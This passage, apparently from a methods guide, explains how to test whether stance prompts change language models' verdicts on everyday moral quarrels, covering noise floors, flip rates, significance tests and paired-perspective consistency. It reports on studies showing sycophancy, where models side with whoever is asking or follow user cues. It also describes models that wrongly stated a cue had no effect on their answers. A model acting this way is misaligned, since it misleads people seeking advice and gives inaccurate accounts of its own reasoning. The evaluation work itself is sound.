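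Using the stance prompt with a one-word answer removes the long answer but keeps the ethical instruction. It should be compared with the bare question and a one-word answer, with reasoning before the answer turned off in both. If the verdicts still change, neither the style of the answer nor longer reasoning can be the cause. In the table, the figure only rises from 31% to 33%, which is harder to interpret. Longer reasoning may explain the whole effect seen with long answers, or the spectator prompt may work by making the model think about the flatmate's side, which it cannot do in one word. The third row, a long answer without the spectator, reached 42%, which favours longer reasoning. If it had stayed at 31%, the spectator prompt would have had an effect that length alone did not.

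### An instruction that pushes the other way

These controls don't show whether the model responded to what the stance prompt asked for or merely to being given an instruction. Testing this requires an instruction with the opposite content. The opposite of an impartial spectator is a partisan, so the prompt might read, "Answer as a loyal friend who is on the writer's side." If this prompt also makes the model fault the writer more often, impartiality cannot explain the increase.

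Blandfort and colleagues based their audit on such pairs, running each choice with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue reworded to favour option B. The choices came from a task about which group to save; BBQ, a test of social bias; and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday dilemmas where the cue favoured a value such as courage or honesty. The team tested five families of models with seven kinds of cue. On average, a cue moved the share of choices by 15.0 points on the group-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Rerunning the questions without any cue moved it by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points.

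The need for both directions is clearest in one result for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. Asked to choose between saving young and old people, it chose the old 42% of the time. When the user expressed a preference for saving the young, this fell to 11%. An experimenter who stopped there would report that the model deferred strongly to the user. But when the user expressed a preference for saving the old, the share also fell, to 26%. Two averages separate what the cue asked for from the fact that there was a cue. With f₀, f_A and f_B as the shares choosing B without a cue, with a cue towards A and with a cue towards B:

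effect of direction = (f_B − f_A) / 2

effect of presence = (f_A + f_B) / 2 − f₀

Here B stands for old people, so the effect of direction is 7.5 points and the effect of presence is −23.5 points. Most of the change came from mentioning a preference, whichever group the user preferred.

Blandfort and colleagues define a backfire as a cue moving choices away from the option it favours. Backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects on the first task and 10.5% on BBQ, but only 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. The cue most like a wise-advisor prompt was the statement that "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour one group. In an extreme case on BBQ, it moved one of DeepSeek's choice rates from 47% to 2% in one direction and 95% in the other. On the task of saving groups, 31% of this cue's significant effects were backfires, and for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, all of them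 were. These cues name the favoured answer, which a stance prompt does not, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about stance prompts. The results do show that an appeal to thoughtfulness can push a model either way.

Testing a cue in only one direction can also miss an effect altogether. With reasoning off, Grok 4.1 Fast showed no preference between saving men and women. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time. Among cases with no detectable initial preference, the two directions had significantly different effects in 44% on the first task and 39% on BBQ.

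Measuring a cue's effect requires comparing the model's answers with and without it, because the model's own account of the effect is unreliable. In 78% of the trials with a significant backfire, the model correctly identified the cue but answered that it had made no difference.

An experimenter could compare an impartial-spectator prompt with two partisan prompts, one asking the model to judge as a friend of the writer and the other as a friend of the flatmate. An impartial verdict should fall between theirs. If the model faults the writer more often as the spectator than as the flatmate's friend, the spectator prompt has made it harsh rather than impartial. A wise-advisor prompt has no obvious opposite, and any single choice, such as a foolish or selfish advisor, tests only one aspect of the prompt.

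### Flip rates in 2,939 everyday quarrels

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) has the largest comparison of verdict flips with a noise floor on everyday moral questions. Its figures show how much verdicts can change when the ethical content of a prompt stays the same, though the study did not test stance prompts. It used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask readers who was in the wrong. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information.

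Four models judged each original post three times at temperature 0.4, and the majority verdict served as the baseline. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven edited versions, and each of the four models judged each version once. Some edits were trivial, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others changed the point of view or added a persuasive touch, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing." Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

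In a separate test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the posts the same and changed the instructions. The baseline asked for the verdict before the explanation. One variant reversed that order, and another moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt. They also let the models answer freely, which changed even more verdicts.

| Model | Noise floor | Trivial edits | Changed point of view | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt |
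|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits had no more effect than rerunning the same prompt. But in the table, DeepSeek's verdicts changed less often when the post was edited than when it was identical, which suggests that the two columns measure different things. The noise floor counts a post if any of its three runs disagreed, while the flip rate compares a single new run with the majority. If a model gives its less common verdict 5% of the time, three runs will disagree about 14% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority only about 6% of the time. A noise floor measured the same way as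 the flip rate would therefore be well below 8.3%, so the trivial edits probably had a small real effect. This is most likely for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate was almost twice even the higher noise floor in the table.

The 24.3% figure for point of view averages two rewrites, one in the third person, which flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and one in the first person, which flipped 21.3%. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite instead changed the forum's language, replacing "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?" The models also received new instructions and labels with it. These changes alter the meaning of the question, because a person can be at fault without being an asshole. Most of the 24.3% may therefore have little to do with point of view. Testing the original posts with the new instructions and labels would have been a useful control.

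Each of the four models judged 100 posts under the changed instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the posts so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts were split equally among four categories of blame. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of posts whose verdicts flip easily, and its noise floor is probably higher than 8.3%. Besides moving the instructions, the system-prompt version shortened the label definitions and added an instruction about the answer's format. Even so, 39% is far above what rerunning GPT-4.1 would produce. If a stance prompt goes in the system prompt, the control should have neutral text there too.

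Asking for an explanation before the verdict affects an answer much as a reflective stance prompt does. It changed 22.8% of verdicts without any ethical instruction and led to more verdicts that blamed everyone or no one. An experimenter who saw that pattern after a wise-advisor prompt might easily mistake it for even-handedness.

The flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the posts 15 times each and used entropy to measure how much the verdicts varied. The predicted chance of a flip after an edit was 15% to 25%, depending on the model, when a model nearly always gave the same verdict, and 35% to 55% when its verdicts varied much more. The correlation between entropy and flips was modest, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the body of the paper, though the abstract gives higher figures. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9% of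 the time. Verdicts that blamed no one flipped far more often, though the paper gives the rate as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another.

In one ambiguous post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him.

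Some of this concentration is noise, because a post with scattered verdicts also flips when nothing has changed. A test of a stance prompt should therefore compare each group of dilemmas with its own noise floor. Twenty flips among settled cases would be much stronger evidence than twenty among cases where the model's verdict already varied between runs.

### Total flips and net shift

Flips that come from rerunning a prompt have no preferred direction. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared repeated runs of the same posts, they counted 78 flips, of which 15 turned against the narrator and 20 cleared the narrator of blame. The rest did not affect whether the narrator was to blame. When they changed the instructions but kept the fixed list of verdicts, 295 flips turned against the narrator and 940 cleared them. Two measures capture this difference. If b dilemmas flip towards faulting the person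 who asks, c flip the other way, and there are N dilemmas in all:

flip rate = (b + c) / N

net shift = (b − c) / N

A stance prompt can have a high flip rate and no net shift if it makes the model fault some people it had cleared and clear others it had faulted, as a careful advisor might. Shaw and colleagues therefore report both the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, and the average of the signed changes, in which opposite changes cancel.

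McNemar's test (1947) checks whether a net shift is larger than chance would produce. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of it to test whether a cost-saving change to how a model is run has made the model less accurate. The test ignores every item on which the two conditions agree. If the change has no net effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

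Kübler and colleagues respond to an earlier proposal to detect damaged models by their flip rate alone. They point out that flips are common even in unaltered models, because of rounding differences like those Thinking Machines described. Their own test is one-sided because they only want to know whether a model has got worse. A stance prompt could move verdicts either way, so testing its effect requires the two-sided version, which doubles the p-value.

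### A worked example with 200 dilemmas

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 dilemmas twice with the bare question and once with the stance prompt. The two bare runs differ on 16 dilemmas, so the noise floor is 8%. The first bare run and the stance run differ on 30, a flip rate of 15%. Of those flips, 20 shift the verdict towards faulting the person who asks and 10 shift it the other way.

The net shift is (20 − 10) / 200, or 5 percentage points. The chance of 20 or more heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin is 4.9%, and doubling it gives a p-value of about 0.10. By the usual standard of 0.05, the experimenter has not shown that the prompt pushes verdicts in one direction. Reporting 4.9% instead would be legitimate only if the experimenter had committed beforehand to the prediction that the prompt would make the model stricter.

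The standard error of the net shift is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = √(30 − 0.5) / 200 ≈ 2.7 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about −0.3 to 10.3 points. It includes both zero and a shift of 10 points, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the advice. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether there is a directional change.

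Pairing the answers by dilemma makes this interval much narrower. If the model faulted 100 people when given the bare question and 110 when given the stance prompt, treating the two totals as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 5 points and an interval from about −5 to 15. Kübler and colleagues estimate that this mistake inflates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 in typical comparisons of models.

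The total number of flips may be stronger evidence of an effect than their direction. With two possible verdicts, whenever the three runs disagree, one of them is the odd one out. If the stance prompt made no difference, the stance run would be the odd one out about as often as the second bare run. Suppose the first bare run is the odd one out on 8 dilemmas, the second on another 8, and the stance run on 22, which fits the totals of 16 and 30. A split of 22 to 8 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.016. In that case, the prompt probably affected the verdicts, even though the direction is unclear.

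The stance prompt may have changed the model's verdicts on particular cases, some in each direction, or it may have made the verdicts less consistent, so that more of them came down to chance. Running the stance prompt a second time would help distinguish these explanations. If its two runs differ on about 16 dilemmas, the model is as consistent as before and its verdicts on some cases have shifted. If they differ on 30 or more, the model has become less consistent.

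### Intervals when each dilemma has many runs

With ten runs in each condition, the 200 dilemmas yield 2,000 answers with the stance prompt and 2,000 without. Ten answers to the same dilemma are not independent, so N in the standard error formula should not be 2,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat related answers as a group. Clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons.

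A simple method gives each dilemma one score, the change in how often the model faults the person. If the model faults the person in 6 of 10 runs without the stance prompt and 8 of 10 with it, that dilemma scores +20 points. The net shift is the average of the 200 scores, and its standard error comes from how much they vary. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty with fewer assumptions. The software draws 200 dilemmas at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each dilemma together, and recalculates the net shift. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *FutureBench* (2026), which compares four prompts on the same questions, uses 5,000 draws.

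Reworded versions of a dilemma belong in the same group as the original, as do versions that swap the labels or the order of the options. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Extra runs and versions make each dilemma's score more precise, but testing whether the result holds for dilemmas in general requires more dilemmas. Lowering the temperature would also reduce the scatter, but Miller advises against changing it for that purpose.

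Using several control prompts and several models requires many tests. Four comparisons on each of five models make 20 tests, and on average one of those will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. *FutureBench* names one comparison as its primary test and calls the others exploratory. Blandfort and colleagues correct for the number of tests, which lowers the share of neutral BBQ cases with a significant difference between the two directions from 39% to 29%. For a stance prompt, the natural primary test compares it with the closest control, not with the bare question.

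### Showing that a prompt changed nothing

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a stance prompt left the verdicts unchanged, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If the true net shift is 5 points and 15% of verdicts flip, an experiment with 200 dilemmas has only about a 45% chance of detecting that shift. About 470 dilemmas would raise the chance to 80%.

Anyone who claims that the prompt changed nothing needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the experimenter must set the limits within which a shift is too small to matter, say 5 points either way. The result passes the test if its 90% interval lies within those limits. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each limit.) In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points, so the result fails the test. If the prompt has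 no net effect and 15% of verdicts flip, an experiment with about 510 dilemmas has an 80% chance of passing.

The experiment must also be able to detect a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method by Kaplan that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. It also includes positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. For the quarrel about the cat, a positive control could add that the flatmate had agreed to the arrangement beforehand. If that doesn't change the verdict, then a stance prompt also leaving it unchanged is very weak evidence that the prompt has no effect on verdicts.

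Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out items that are unlikely to flip, since these add work without helping the test. In the worked example, dropping the 170 dilemmas on which the two runs agreed would leave the p-value at 0.10 but raise the net shift from 5 points to 33. An experimenter who follows this advice should use separate trial runs to choose the dilemmas and say that the shift applies only to dilemmas that are likely to flip.

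An equivalence test on the net shift can also miss flips that cancel out. A prompt that reversed 40 verdicts in each direction would change the advice given to 80 of 200 people but have a net shift of zero. Claiming that the prompt changed no verdicts therefore requires a second limit on how far the flip rate can exceed the noise floor.

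## Checking consistency across paired versions of a dilemma

An impartial judge should blame the same person whoever tells the story. Suppose the person who left the cat alone asks a model who was at fault, and the flatmate then asks about the same weekend. If the model clears each of them in turn, its verdicts favour whoever is asking. A stance prompt that makes verdicts impartial should make such contradictions rarer, while one that only softens the tone should not change how often they occur.

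This test doesn't need an agreed right answer, which is a great advantage because people often disagree about moral questions. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed people posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum's top comment and a language model had both blamed the writer. In 27% of cases, participants still judged that the writer was not in the wrong. An experimenter doesn't need to settle such disagreements to see that two conflicting verdicts on the same quarrel cannot both be right.

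Running the same version of a dilemma twice measures how much the verdict varies by chance, which is different from consistency across paired versions. A model that reliably sides with the narrator could give the same verdict on every rerun and still contradict itself on every pair. Chance variation also causes occasional contradictions in models that don't favor the narrator.

### Four kinds of pair

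| What changes | First version | Second version | Consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells the story | "I left my flatmate's cat alone for the weekend." | "My flatmate left my cat alone for the weekend." | Opposite answers to "Was I more at fault?" |
| Grammatical person | "I left my flatmate's cat alone." | "Person A left Person B's cat alone." | The same person at fault |
| Order of considerations | The cat came to no harm; the flatmate didn't know. | The flatmate didn't know; the cat came to no harm. | The same answer |
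| An irrelevant detail | The story alone | The story, plus the colour of the front door | The same answer |

A model that answers "You were in the wrong" to everything passes tests that change only the order or irrelevant details. It fails when each party tells the story, because a consistent model would give the two parties opposite answers. Huang's approve and oppose questions guard against fixed answers in the same way. An experimenter who uses only pairs that call for the same answer could mistake a model that never changes its answer for an impartial one.

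### The contradiction rate

The contradiction rate is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts cannot both be right:

contradiction rate = contradictory pairs / all pairs tested

Which pairs of verdicts count as contradictory depends on the question. If each party asks "Was I in the wrong?", a model can consistently answer yes to both, since two people can both behave badly. It can also consistently answer no to both, since it's possible that neither did. "Which of us was more at fault?" is a stricter test. Apart from ties, two verdicts contradict each other if both favor the narrator or both go against the narrator.

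Suppose an experimenter gives a model 100 two-sided conflicts, using the stricter question. Without a stance prompt, the model sides with the narrator both times in 45 conflicts and blames the same person both times in the other 55. With an impartial-spectator prompt, the numbers are again 45 and 55, but 160 of the 200 answers now express sympathy for the other party, up from 60. Anyone reading a single answer would probably find it fairer than before, but in 45 conflicts each party would still hear that the other was more to blame.

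The equal totals don't prove that the prompt had no effect. If it resolved 12 contradictions and created 12 new ones, the formula for a net shift gives a standard error of √24 / 100, or 4.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about −9.6 to 9.6 points, so the true contradiction rate could have fallen by almost 10 points. With 1,500 conflicts and the same proportion of changes, the interval would extend only about 2.5 points each way.

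A lower count can also be misleading. The next table adds three other prompts for the same conflicts, again with invented results.

| Outcome in 100 conflicts | No stance prompt | Prompt that adds blame | Prompt that adds abstentions | Prompt that adds impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the narrator both times | 45 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Sides against the narrator both times | 0 | 40 | 0 | 5 |
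| Blames the same person both times | 55 | 55 | 22 | 85 |
| Abstains at least once | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Contradiction rate, all pairs | 45% | 45% | 18% | 15% |
| Contradiction rate, pairs with two verdicts | 45% | 45% | 45% | 15% |

The first row shows a large improvement under all three prompts, but the prompt that adds blame only makes the model side against narrators, and the prompt that adds abstentions leaves it as partial as before when it does answer. The number of abstentions therefore needs to appear beside the contradiction rate. The rate among pairs with two verdicts also helps, although a model may abstain mostly on the hardest conflicts, which would make the remaining pairs look more consistent.

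Chance variation adds contradictions of both kinds. A model that tossed a coin for every verdict would side with the narrator both times in about 25 conflicts and against the narrator both times in another 25. Its contradiction rate would be 50%, though it favours nobody. Subtracting one kind from the other removes this effect:

narrator's advantage = (pairs siding with the narrator twice − pairs siding against the narrator twice) / all pairs

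The narrator's advantage is 0 for the coin. In the table, it is 45 points without a stance prompt, −35 with the prompt that adds blame, and 5 with the one that adds impartiality. If a stance prompt lowered the contradiction rate but left the narrator's advantage unchanged, the verdicts would be steadier but no fairer.

### Conflicts told by both parties

*ELEPHANT* has the largest collection of such pairs, with 1,591. Each begins with a post from r/AmITheAsshole whose writer the forum judged not to be at fault. GPT-4o then retold the story from the wrongdoer's side. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. The models could answer only "YTA" ("you're the asshole") or "NTA" ("not the asshole"). GPT-4o cleared both women, while Gemini cleared the daughter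 and blamed the mother.

On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. Llama 3 8B had the highest, at 68%. Choosing each verdict by coin flip would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs, so rates above 60% are strong evidence of siding with the narrator. Rates of 15% or 22% are harder to interpret, because a model could reach them by judging impartially or by blaming most people who ask. For example, a model that answered "YTA" at random 60% of the time would clear both narrators in 16% of pairs.

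*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats clearing both sides as the clearest sign that a model is too accommodating, because it "requires inconsistent moral judgments". That holds if somebody was at fault. *ELEPHANT* makes this likely by using conflicts in which the forum's verdict favoured one side, but a model's verdict may reasonably differ from the forum's. If the model's verdict was that nobody had done wrong, it could only express this by answering "NTA" to both versions.

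A model can also score well by not giving a verdict, because only an explicit "NTA" to both sides counts against it. Two versions of Llama 3 8B that the *ELEPHANT* team retrained to be less accommodating scored 0%, the best possible score, but both failed to give either verdict on most prompts.

When the models could answer freely, they validated the feelings or perspective of both narrators in 60% of pairs. This is consistent, since both people in a quarrel can have good reason to be upset. Gemini validated both narrators in 52% of pairs but cleared both of wrongdoing in only 15%. Counting sympathetic answers would have greatly overstated how often its verdicts favored both narrators.

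In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran the same pairs on GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. Their "objective" prompt instructed the model to put accuracy above agreement, judge claims on their merits and remain respectful. It did not mention impartiality between the parties to a quarrel, so it resembles the impartial-spectator prompt but is not an example of one. Two other prompts called for flattery, one mild and one strong. The style measures in the table come from a separate set of more than 8,000 questions.

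| System prompt | Clears both narrators | Validates the user | Avoids direct guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| Objective | 19.4% | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| Mild flattery | 40.7% | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| Strong flattery | 62.7% | 94.3% | 90.5% |

The objective prompt reduced validation by 28 points, but it reduced how often the model cleared both narrators by only 5. The smaller drop is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of conflicts. The model may have judged more impartially, or it may just have become more willing to blame whoever was asking. Measuring how often it blamed both narrators would help distinguish between these explanations.

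The two flattering prompts produced almost identical rates of validation and indirectness, but the model cleared both narrators far more often under strong flattery. An experimenter who looked only at those two measures of style would have concluded that the prompts had the same effect.

### First person and third person

Isley and colleagues compared verdicts on first-person posts with verdicts on the same posts rewritten to be about "Person A". The models gave free-form answers, so a separate model had to judge which answer put less fault on the writer. Isley and colleagues restricted this comparison to the act the writer had asked about. Differences in sympathy, hedging, warmth or directness did not count if both answers reached the same conclusion. A test of a stance prompt needs to separate verdict from style in this way, because the prompt is likely to change all of those features.

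A pair scored 1 if the first-person answer was softer on the writer, 0 if the third-person answer was softer, and ½ if they agreed. With f and t as the shares of pairs in which the first-person and third-person answers were softer:

average score = ½ + (f − t) / 2

A score of 0.5 means the model, overall, judged the writer no more leniently when the writer was the one asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

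Isley and colleagues then asked for receptiveness, a manner that shows willingness to engage with the other person's view, for example by acknowledging it and hedging one's own claims. This request about manner also shifted the verdicts towards the user on 200 posts whose writers the forum had blamed. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so f − t went from −6 points to +12, and Gemini's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answers first and then restyled them without changing the judgment, the answers became much more receptive, but the scores hardly moved, reaching 0.48 and 0.50.

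A wise-advisor prompt often implies the same gentle manner, so this result complicates the prediction that a change of tone doesn't affect contradictions. Such a prompt might make verdicts less impartial by making the model kinder to whoever is asking. An experimenter could test for this with a control prompt that requests only a receptive manner.

Like a net shift, the average score lets opposite changes cancel out, so it doesn't measure how often paired verdicts contradict each other. Such changes can be common. In older models, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's third-person rewrites flipped 27% of verdicts. To test consistency, the experimenter should report f and t separately.

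Deciding whether two free-text answers agree can also be difficult. In one post, the writer had called a friend's political opinion stupid. The model answered the first-person version with an unqualified "YTA". In the third-person version, it said Person A had acted "slightly wrongly" and defended much of their broader position. The judge counted these as the same verdict because both condemned the insult. That is defensible if the question is who was at fault, but it hides a large difference in how much fault the model assigned.

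Changing the grammatical person is also a weaker test of impartiality than letting each party tell the story. The third-person version hides who is asking but keeps the facts the writer chose to include. When the two-sided pairs from *ELEPHANT* were rewritten in the third person, the share in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%. A model's verdict can therefore be unaffected by who is asking and still favour the person whose account was given.

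### Order and irrelevant remarks

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tests in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. By their criteria, a morally robust model should reach the same judgment when the considerations are reordered or split across two messages, when the user's stated view changes, and when the user adds irrelevant remarks. It should change its judgment when a relevant new fact calls for it.

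The team took 200 short dilemmas from *MoReBench*, each with one reason for an action and one against. A simulated user described the case, gave the two reasons and ended with "So what do I do?" The team varied these elements to produce 48,000 conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated every recommendation, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

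| Change to the conversation | Effect on the final judgment |
|---|---|
| The two reasons swap places | Reverses it in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model |
| The reasons arrive in two messages instead of one | Reverses it in 10% to 24% of cases |
| The user states a view | Moves it towards that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points, on average, in three models; no significant effect in Claude |
| The user talks about the weather | No effect |
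| The user adds a relevant new fact | Moves it in the right direction by up to 0.66 points, on average |

Some of these reversals would have occurred if the same prompts had been rerun, since answers are not fully repeatable even at a temperature of 0. But chance cannot explain why all four models gave more weight to whichever reason came second when the reasons came in separate messages. When both reasons came in one message, their order had no significant effect. A stance prompt that seems to produce stable judgments on single questions could therefore fail to do so in a conversation, which is how people usually seek advice.

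The test that adds a relevant new fact catches a model that never changes its advice, which would pass all the other tests. In one case, the model had advised a hotel guest to expose the resort's unethical practices, and the guest replied that there was no WiFi and only two hours left before departure. Claude came closest to this rigidity on dilemmas about the conduct of AI systems, where new reasons in favour of an action moved its judgment by only 0.15 points. If a stance prompt had reduced the effect of relevant facts as well as the effect of the order, it would have made the model more rigid rather than more impartial.

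The weather did not affect the models' verdicts, but Shaw and colleagues got a different result when they also placed their short emotional stories before 250 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The stories changed the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 points on average, in directions that differed from model to model. Most of their models were small, which may explain the difference. The type of detail may also matter, since a story about a foul smell could affect how a model interprets the case that follows, while small talk about the weather is easy to ignore. Experimenters should test several irrelevant details before concluding that a stance prompt prevents such details from affecting a model's verdicts.

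### Directional blindness

A prompt can also reduce contradictions by making a model less responsive to everything. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested this by adding a note that said, without argument, that experts or a large majority favoured one answer. Helpful notes favoured the benchmark's answer, and misleading notes favoured the other option. Nine models answered 2,000 moral and 1,000 factual questions with two options each, giving 972,000 responses.

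On factual questions, the strongest notes led models to correct 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. The models thus followed the notes on moral questions about equally often whether the notes led towards the benchmark's answer or away from it, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

The result on moral questions is weaker than it looks because, without any note, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. If the benchmark's labels are unrelated to a model's own answers, using them to sort the notes into helpful and misleading is much like sorting them at random. Both groups would then show similar flip rates even if the model responded well to good moral reasons.

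A system prompt described the model as an "autonomous evaluator" and instructed it not to conform to outside consensus without evidence, much like an impartial-spectator prompt. On moral questions, the share of right answers that the models abandoned after misleading notes fell from 37.1% to 16.3%, and the share of wrong answers that they corrected after helpful notes fell from 36.8% to 17.2%. The models had become harder to move in either direction. Comparing only the answers with and without misleading notes would have missed this and shown an impressive gain in consistency.

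### Differences that are legitimate

Two versions of a story may deserve different verdicts because their narrators may report different facts. The person who left the cat might say that two days' food was enough, while the flatmate might mention that the cat needs medicine every evening. A judge who heard each account separately could reasonably side with its teller both times. The verdicts would conflict, but each would follow from the facts in that account.

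This problem affects the pairs in *ELEPHANT*. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026), Wang found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate of clearing both sides by 13 points, though the rate remained substantial. Some of that drop may have another cause, since simple quarrels are probably easier both to retell faithfully and to judge consistently.

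Missing details matter less when the experimenter compares two prompts on the same pairs, because the details are missing under both. But they still cause some contradictions that even a perfectly impartial prompt cannot remove. To reduce these, an experimenter can list the facts of each conflict and have both parties mention all of them, so that only the teller and the wording differ.

Other changes can also carry information. Expert opinion is some evidence about a hard question, so a model that gives it a little weight is not necessarily failing. The order of considerations can be informative too, because in a real conversation a person may save the one that troubles them most for last. Before running the test, the experimenter has to decide which differences an impartial judge would ignore, and that decision is a moral judgment.

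Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. A model that always sided with the older party, or with whoever owned the cat, would never contradict itself when the narrator changed. It would pass the scoring in *ELEPHANT* even if it blamed the wronged person in both versions of every conflict. Likewise, a stance prompt that resolves ten contradictions by blaming the wronged party in both versions lowers the contradiction rate as much as one that resolves all ten correctly. Because each pair comes with the forum's verdict, an experimenter can separate the consistent pairs in which the model agrees with the forum from those in which it reverses the forum's verdict.

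## Reading the verdict from a free-text answer

People who ask a model for advice usually get several paragraphs, and the verdict can be anywhere in them. An experimenter testing a stance prompt on such answers has to find the verdict without letting the tone affect the result. One way is transcription, in which a person or a second model reads each answer and records which verdict it states, without judging whether that verdict is right. A reader who thinks the flatmate deserved an apology should still record "You were not in the wrong" as clearing the person who left the cat.

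### From the answer to the record

The experimenter first decides which labels the reader can give an answer. In the cat example, option A could be that the person was in the wrong and option B that they were not. A third label, "no commitment", covers answers that never settle on either.

The model then answers every dilemma in its own words, with and without the stance prompt. The experimenter mixes the two sets of answers, hides the prompts and removes phrases that echo the stance prompt, such as "as an impartial observer". The reader still needs to see the question and the two options, because an answer like "Yes, I think so" doesn't identify which option the model chose.

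Removing a phrase can change an answer's meaning. "As an impartial observer, I think you were in the wrong" can safely lose its first four words. But in "An impartial observer would say you were in the wrong, though I see why you went", the verdict is somebody else's. Deleting "An impartial observer would say" would make it the model's own, so it is safer to replace "An impartial observer" with "Someone else".

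Two readers then label every answer separately, because a single reader's labels would hide uncertainty in the abstention rate. The experimenter keeps their disagreements instead of making them settle on one label. Suppose that in 200 answers without the stance prompt, both readers find no commitment in 18 and disagree about another 12. The abstention rate is then between 9% and 15%. Suppose that in 200 answers with the prompt, both find no commitment in 30 and disagree about another 20, which puts the rate between 15% and 25%. The prompt probably increased abstention, but the increase could be anywhere from 0 to 16 points, depending on which reader is right about each disputed answer.

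A keyword search is less reliable than a reader at finding the verdict in a free-text answer. Kim and Flanigan used a program that took the first "Option A" or "Option B" in a response as the answer. This works if the response contains nothing else, but one of their prompts asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first. A response that explained why Option A was tempting and then chose Option B would have counted as A.

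A reader's mistakes can also look like flips. If the verdicts are stable but the reader mislabels 1% of answers at random, about 2% of comparisons between two sets of answers will show a false flip. The noise floor includes these errors if the reader labels the reruns the same way.

### When the style gives the prompt away

An answer written in the voice of a wise advisor may still be recognizable after its telltale phrases are removed. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses similar clues in a prompt that asks a model to guess a hidden instruction from a response's "tone, structure, format, personality, or any verbal quirks".

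Such guesses can be wrong. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) describes two models trying to identify the author of a news summary written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek R1 named Claude, citing the summary's "extreme formality" and "academic phrasing". Llama 3.3 also described the style as formal but attributed the summary to Llama.

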